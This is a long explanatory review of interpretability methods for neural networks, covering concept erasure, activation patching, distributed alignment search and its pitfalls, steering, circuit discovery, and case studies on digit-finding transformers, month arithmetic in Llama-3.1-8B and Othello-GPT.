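Erasure experiments usually examine a finished model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) instead follows 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. It compares how well a probe could decode each property with how sensitive the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) was to that property.

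To do this, they used the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. They calculated what share of the squared gradient lies in the subspace a probe uses. If that share is 4% and a random subspace of the same size would capture 1%, the score is log₂(4/1) = 2. They then subtracted the score of a probe fitted to random labels and called the difference Concept Energy.

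For several properties, the two measures diverged during training. In the third layer of Pythia-1B, the decodability of part of speech and of noun categories rose and stayed high, while their Concept Energy peaked early and then fell. The Concept Energy of token frequency also fell after an early peak, but rose again later. The model's predictions came closest to raw token frequencies at step 128 of 143,000 and then moved away from them, although a probe could still decode the frequencies.

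These results do not show that the properties stopped mattering. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy remained positive in 90% of measurements on Pythia-1B, so the loss was usually more sensitive to a property's subspace than to the control's. Concept Energy is a share, so it also falls when the loss becomes more sensitive to other directions. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be small for a property whose complete removal would greatly harm performance. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

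### What positive and null results support

If removing a property does much more damage than a well-matched control, the model's output on the tested inputs depends on something in the removed directions. Attributing the damage to the property itself requires evidence that no correlated property is responsible. When a component is removed, the conclusion also depends on what replaces its output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation on attention heads linked to reasoning because mean ablation hardly distinguished them from other heads. It therefore claims only that the heads are necessary when the alternative is complete removal.

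A null result is evidence that the rest of the model can work without the component, or without the linear form of the property at that layer. Before concluding even this, researchers should check that their measure could have detected an effect. Accuracy can stay the same while the model assigns much less probability to the right answer, so they should measure both. A null result is more convincing if it holds when they erase the property at every layer, or ablate likely backups along with the component.

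Such a conclusion has to be limited to the conditions tested. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not harm word prediction, but prediction got worse when they hid the words and erased the boundaries from middle layers. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries partway through its computation and rely on them little by the end.

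## Swapping internal values between inputs

Ablation can show that a model's output depends on an internal value, but it usually makes the output worse, which can happen for many reasons. Patching replaces the value with the one the model computes for a different input, so a researcher with a theory of what the value represents can predict specifically what the new output should be.

### Patching step by step

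Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. See whether the model still answers "Rome".

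If the model answers "Paris" after the swap, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Zeroing the component could have shown only that "Rome" became less likely.

Researchers can patch in either direction. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe a clean run on the original prompt and a corrupt run on a version that lacks the information the task needs. Noising puts a corrupt value into the clean run, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupt run, to test whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can disagree when several components work together:

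| How the model uses two heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No effect | Restores the answer |
| It needs both heads | Breaks the answer | No effect |

A researcher who only used noising would miss both heads in the first row, just as ablation misses a head that has a backup.

### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

In the landmark example, the only prediction is that the output will follow the stored value. A stricter test, called an interchange intervention, starts from an algorithm the network might be using. The researcher sets one of the algorithm's variables to the value it has for another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

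*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm first computes B₁, which is true if the first two inputs are equal, and B₂, which is true if the last two are equal. It then outputs true if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

They compare this algorithm with a small neural network whose first layer has four units: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two units are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the hypothesis is that they represent B₁ and that the last two represent B₂. The table shows one swap:

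| Run | Input | First-layer units | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | true | false | false |
| Source | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | false | true | false |
| Original, with B₁ from the source | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | false | false | true |

Both inputs normally give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap, and the network outputs "true" as well. The swap cannot have worked by copying the source input's output, because that was also "false".

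Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) treats an algorithm with an IIA of 100% as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the swaps tested.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard express its main condition as

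τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables after an intervention, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating the values gives the same result as running the algorithm with the matching intervention. IIA estimates how often the two results have the same output.

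A high IIA means little if the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. For example, the hypothesis "this activation contains the final answer" is true of the last layer of any network, so swapping that layer will always confirm it.

### Learning which subspace to swap

In the small network, each variable has its own units. In a language model, a variable may instead occupy a subspace that cuts across many neurons. To swap only that subspace, researchers compute

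h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_o is the activation for the original input and h_c is the activation for the source input. The columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Rᵀh_c and Rᵀh_o give the two activations' coordinates along those directions, and R turns the difference between them back into a vector that can be added to h_o. Everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was. With a single direction v, the formula becomes h = h_o + (v·h_c − v·h_o)v.

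Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R while keeping the model's weights fixed. For each training pair, it patches the subspace, runs the remaining layers, and records the probability of the output the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts R to reduce the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | hₙ),

where yₙ is the algorithm's output after the nth swap, hₙ is the patched activation, and N is the number of swaps. Researchers measure IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

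DAS is trained on the model's output, whereas a probe is trained on labels. The subspace DAS finds therefore has a demonstrated effect on behaviour, unlike what a probe finds. But DAS can select any subspace that produces the right output after a swap, including one the model does not normally use.

### The subspace illusion

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the model outputs whatever value it has. The output is therefore always 0, so the concept has no influence on it.

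Suppose we now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's position along v is 1/√2 and the original's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 × v, which is (1, 1), to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the model used the concept.

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
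| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either coordinate alone has no effect. Patching along the diagonal direction takes a difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and writes part of it into the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task Li and Janson used. In this task, a sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

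Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries this signal, inside that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in scores. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

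| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

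Patching the MLP direction has a substantial effect, but most of it disappears when the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero is removed. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the separately calculated direction that most affects the attention of three name-copying heads.

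MLPs have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

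They also argue that editing facts can mislead in the same way. Changing an MLP's weights can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But the edit can work by activating a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show that the MLP stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction had an IIA of only about 4%, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their own replication. Someone relying on IIA would have concluded that the MLP search had failed.

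Makelov and colleagues prefer the difference in scores because several components often contribute to one signal, and three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that the measure can exaggerate trivial changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the difference in scores falls by about 50% even though the model's behaviour is the same. That is a fair warning, but the model in this experiment favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and reducing the difference in scores by 46.7% lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

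Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a faithful direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second activation plus the third. The third activation carries x to the output. But removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

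That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes the whole-MLP patch and the random weights.

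Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Each direction only has to produce one answer and may not work for any other fact. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. They also recommend checking the result by other means. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check matters by describing a patch that links two unrelated properties without needing a dormant direction.

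Suppose one coordinate represents the gender of a sentence's subject, with −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second represents its number, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Later layers use only the second coordinate to choose between "is" and "are". "The man" is at (−2, 1) and "the woman" is at (2, 1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), so the model writes "are". This makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb.

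The model's ordinary behaviour would expose this mistake, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". A mistake like this is harder to catch when the false algorithm gives the same answers as the true one on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such links in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that passing the intervention test is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

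### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, so it misses any variables that a model represents in another form. More flexible maps could find them, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, essentially any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

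Two of the proof's five assumptions explain most of the result. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation and look up the value of any variable the algorithm uses. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that produces it, so after a swap the map can return an activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

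Tiago Pimentel and colleagues had raised the same problem for perfect probes. The 2025 proof, which Pimentel co-wrote, shows that intervening on the network does not remove it.

The researchers used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about two people, like those Makelov and colleagues used. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. IIA reached 100% with randomly initialised models of every size.

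The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map had a near-perfect IIA throughout training. However, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that it can be found from limited data. A map that has merely memorised its examples should fail on new ones. The experiments partly support this reply, since the non-linear maps had a low IIA when the test sentences used names absent from training. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which maps to allow are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

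Testing on new names and comparing with a random network are therefore easy controls that would have shown the perfect scores to be misleading. These controls don't determine how flexible a map should be, and the 2025 paper gives no general rule. It recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the property is linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Activations the model never produces

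Each value in a patch comes from a real input, but the patch may combine values that never occur together on any real input. In the two-coordinate example of the illusion, the model produces only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the patch creates (0, 1).

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to avoid creating activations outside the model's natural range when swapping values. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. With enough swaps, some activations will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

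They then measured how far activations move from their natural range under three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed among themselves. These results contradict Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the natural range by construction.

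Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. It can also be harmless if a layer responds only to the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. But divergence can make a network reach the expected answer in a way it normally wouldn't, as Grant and colleagues show with a small example. Their network has three ReLU units and outputs class A if their sum is above zero and class B otherwise. The researchers took two examples of each class and added the average difference between the classes to each B example to turn it into an A.

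| Activation | Three units | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| Second A example | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| Either B example | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| First B example, altered | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| Second B example, altered | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

Both alterations produce the expected answer, but the first does so through the third unit, which is zero for every natural example. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The side effects may also appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same alteration gives class A in some contexts but an unrelated class C in others where C would not normally appear.

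Their remedy is to add a penalty to DAS for unnatural activations. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the algorithm's variables already have the values they should have after the swap, and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

½‖h − h*‖² − ½ cos(h, h*),

where h is the patched activation and cos is the cosine similarity. Training minimises this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, together with the usual DAS loss.

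In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the researchers learned subspaces using a modified version of the penalty without the DAS loss. The divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with either method. The subspaces learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training, which is more useful than the lower divergence itself.

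The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. A patched activation can also be close to natural ones and still activate an unused pathway. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful, because that depends on the claim being made. They recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

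### Steering as weaker evidence

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its output. A patch succeeds only if the two inputs' activations differ along a direction that also affects the output. Steering requires only that the direction affect the output. In the two-coordinate example, adding (0, 1) to any activation changes the output, although the model never uses that coordinate without intervention.

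Steering also gives the researcher more freedom than patching, because a patch takes its value from another input, while the researcher chooses the strength of a steering vector. Nadaf tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 5 times the original vector, and reported the best result across strengths and layers. Success shows that intervening at that point can push the model towards a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model normally produces that behaviour the same way.

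Nadaf's steering vectors are the function vectors whose answers the nonlinear probes were trained to decode. Each is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the answer could not be decoded. To test this, he applied the model's output weights to each layer's activations on unsteered prompts, and counted the answer as decodable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens often enough.

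In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer could not be decoded at any layer. The clearest case was naming capital cities with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering succeeded 88% of the time and decoding succeeded at most 5.6% of the time. In only three combinations, the answer could be decoded but steering failed.

The nonlinear probes found the answer in five of the ten cases. The other five are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of them concern object colour, where the control probes scored so high that a real probe could barely have outscored them.

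The two scores also measure different things. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually of up to five tokens, whereas decoding is scored only on the next token. Another possible explanation is that a function vector specifies the task without containing the answer. Nadaf favours this explanation because the vectors gave mostly unrelated tokens when passed through the output weights. The later layers would then compute the capital, so the answer need not be present where the researcher intervenes.

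### Different circuits that pass the same test

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task. One automated method removes connections one at a time, starting with those that affect the output least when patched. If two circuits found this way differ, researchers might naturally assume that the model uses two mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a copying task in which the model must predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They chose the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set that mixed frequencies. They ran each of the five token sets three times in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

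The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But even repeated searches within the same band found different circuits, and connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions confirmed that the model could use activations from one band in place of those from another.

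To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both their connections and what they computed. The negative result for frequency bands is therefore informative, but it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

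A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections the search had removed. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit that passes the looser test may therefore depend on connections outside it.

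## Three cases taken from probe to causal test

One test rarely settles whether a model uses the structure that a probe finds in it. Researchers followed a probe with several interventions on the same structure in a small network that finds digits, in the circles of months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, and in networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The digit network does not pass on its intermediate results from the places where probes find them. Llama uses its circle of months to identify a month but not to add to that month. The Othello networks use the board state that probes find in them.

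### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder on division by B. In base 16, for example, the number 300 has the digits 1, 2 and 12, because 300 = 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12. The formula finds them like this:

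| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder on division by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 18.75 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 |

The task suits a causal test because we know from the formula which intermediate results to look for: the power B^D, the quotient, and the quotient rounded down. Three 10-layer networks, each started from different random weights, answered an average of 99.83% of test questions correctly. These questions paired numbers and bases that had never appeared together in training.

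Linear probes recovered every quantity in the formula. At the token for D, they recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient, rounded or not, with 0.96. At an output position, they recovered the answer with 0.94. The layers where the probes worked best followed the order of the formula, with the power in layer 0, the quotient in layer 2 and the answer in layer 9. A researcher with only these results would probably conclude that the network works through the formula step by step.

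Two baselines weaken that conclusion. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the activations do make it easier to decode. But probes could also decode much of it from untrained networks. For the quotient, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one, compared with 98% for the power and 89% for the answer. The probes could therefore decode the quotient mostly because of how random layers mix their inputs.

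Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions get from the token for D. One position can affect a later one only through attention, so they blocked the output positions from attending to that token at chosen layers and left all other attention unchanged.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 to 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 0 to 9 (all) | 32.06% |
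| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |

The output depends most on the information it receives in layer 1, which comes from the activations that layer 0 produced. Blocking layers 2 to 9 cuts off the activations from which the quotient is easiest to decode, but accuracy stays at 91%. However, a probe can also decode the quotient fairly well from earlier activations, so this experiment can't rule out that the output uses the quotient from those.

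Patching can do this. For each prompt, at every layer, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with the values from a donor prompt. They left the activations at the token itself unchanged. Each donor prompt differed from the original in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer.

The quotient depends on all three numbers, so a network that reads it from this token should respond to a change in any of them. With N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 2. If a donor has N = 700, its quotient rounds down to 43, which leaves a remainder of 11 on division by 16, so the network would answer 11 if it read the quotient from this token.

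| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore get from this token which digit to find, but no information about N or B that affects the answer. The same patch in layer 1 alone switched 68% of answers to the donor's (43% to 81% across the three networks), so the information about D passes through several layers.

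N, B and D might still combine somewhere else before they reach the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do most of the task. They kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions, and accuracy was still 93.4%. Of the 18 connections kept in at least one of the three networks, 17 were kept in all three. These connections carry N, B and D to the output by mostly separate routes.

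Darade and Thorat do not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers. The network could still follow the formula by dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder there. They show only that the token for D does not pass the output the quotient that a probe finds at that token. They suggest that this quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an operation that the output positions need also runs at the token for D, even if nothing uses the result.

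### Six months after August

Llama's mistakes are a reason to doubt that it answers month questions by moving round a circle. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from February to June. Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on intervals of up to 24 months. It answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of them when the count passed December.

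To find where the model combines the month with the interval, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace to swap between inputs. One swap copies the activations in that subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the subspace holds the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

Swapping the starting month at the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, gave the predicted answer 93.4% of the time, and swapping the interval there did so 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked 85.2% of the time. The MLP therefore seems to take in the month and the interval and write something that determines the answer. Separate searches on weekdays, hours of the day and plain addition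 identified the same layer.

If the model rotated a circle at this step, the answer's circle should appear there. Feucht and colleagues looked for it using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. They found the circle at the word for the month in many layers, but at the last token they could not reliably find the answer's circle before layers 22 to 25. This null result is fairly weak on its own, because the probe searches only the five directions along which the activations vary most and would miss a circle in other directions.

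Swapping values between different kinds of question is a stronger test. When the researchers put the layer 18 value from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions with sums of the same size.

Patching in the opposite direction distinguishes the two hypotheses more clearly. March can be the answer because the sum is 3 or because it is 15. Both sums fall on the same point of a circle of months, but they are different numbers in ordinary addition. When the researchers patched from month questions into addition questions, the model gave different numbers for the two sums and never answered with a month. It gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the patched value may leave the hundreds digit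 undetermined because month questions never need one.

The same patch also helps explain the errors past December. When Llama got a month question wrong, the patch still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but then failed to convert a number such as 30 into a month.

### How 28 neurons add

Feucht and colleagues found the 28 addition neurons by looking in the layer 18 MLP for neurons whose output falls largely within the subspace for the sum. They make up about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The table shows accuracy when these 28 are set to zero and when all the others are set to zero instead. Intervals run up to one full cycle.

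| Task | Unaltered model | The 28 set to zero | All others set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing roughly 14,000 other neurons does far less damage than removing these 28, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But accuracy without the 28 stays well above chance, so the model must have other ways to reach some of the answers.

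The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron adds a vector in a shared plane whose length depends on the inputs, and the vectors sum to one at the angle 2π(a + b)/T, where T is the period. For 18 + 4, the sum for the group with period 5 is at the angle for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the sum for the group with period 2 is at the angle for even numbers. Together, the groups single out 22. When the researchers set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

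A steering experiment gives weaker support for this account than the swaps and ablations do. The researchers fitted probes for the periodic features on plain addition, then used them to set a new sum in month, weekday and hour questions. On average the answers followed the new sum, but only when the researchers made the features ten times their normal size. This weakens the evidence because an edit that large may take the activations well outside their usual range. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "Seven months after January" and largely failing on "Three months after January".

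The results for weekdays are also less consistent than those for months. Patching into addition works if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this discrepancy. They studied only Llama-3.1-8B, asked only about counting forwards, and did not examine how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Which claims about the circles conflict

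Engels and colleagues had concluded that circles are the fundamental unit of computation in the same kind of task. At the word for the day or month, they changed the activation's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

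Two coordinates are therefore enough for later layers to identify the day or month in the question, but labelled points in any arrangement could also be enough if later layers had learned to recognise them. The intervention also stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition happens just after this, in layer 18.

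The two studies therefore conflict only if "computation" includes the addition itself. For Llama, the evidence favours Feucht and colleagues on that step. They did not test Mistral 7B, which might work differently.

A third study may seem to contradict them more directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that geometry inside a model is "not merely incidental". All twelve researchers on the addition study also worked on this one.

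Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B over questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered the activations from one day to another. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours and sometimes shift to unrelated words.

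They measured how natural the outputs were by fitting another curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up how far each steered path strayed from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found ran closer to the activation curve than a straight line does, with an R² for weekdays of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

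This is consistent with the finding about addition, because Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28. By that layer, the model has computed the sum and the circle of answers has appeared. Layer 28 is also close to the output, where one would expect activations to be arranged much like the output probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that they changed only outputs, not the intermediate steps of a computation.

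Researchers disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves an activation in Mistral towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time between the days. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

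They also repeated Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiment with the same prompts, but in layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output now changed in steps, barely moving while the activation was near one weekday and then changing quickly on the way to the next. Smooth steering near the output is therefore poor evidence that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

Uncertainty about the day does not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed about as closely aligned with one of the two days as before.

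### A board decoded from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its input is only a list of tile names, with no rules, disc colours or picture of the board.

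After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

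They then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error over the eight layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could not work out the board from an untrained network, so training must have made the board easier to read.

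To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes, Li and colleagues chose a tile and changed the activations until the probe's output for that tile switched to a different state. They edited the activations at the last move, in layer 4 and every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board from information the edit had not changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

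Across 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

This is good evidence because the procedure changed the activations only to alter the probe's output. Unlike distributed alignment search, it did not select changes that would produce particular outputs from the network. The unreachable boards also make it hard to argue that the network was recalling similar games. Li and colleagues also edited one tile at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the top move. In the network trained on random games, the tiles with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal.

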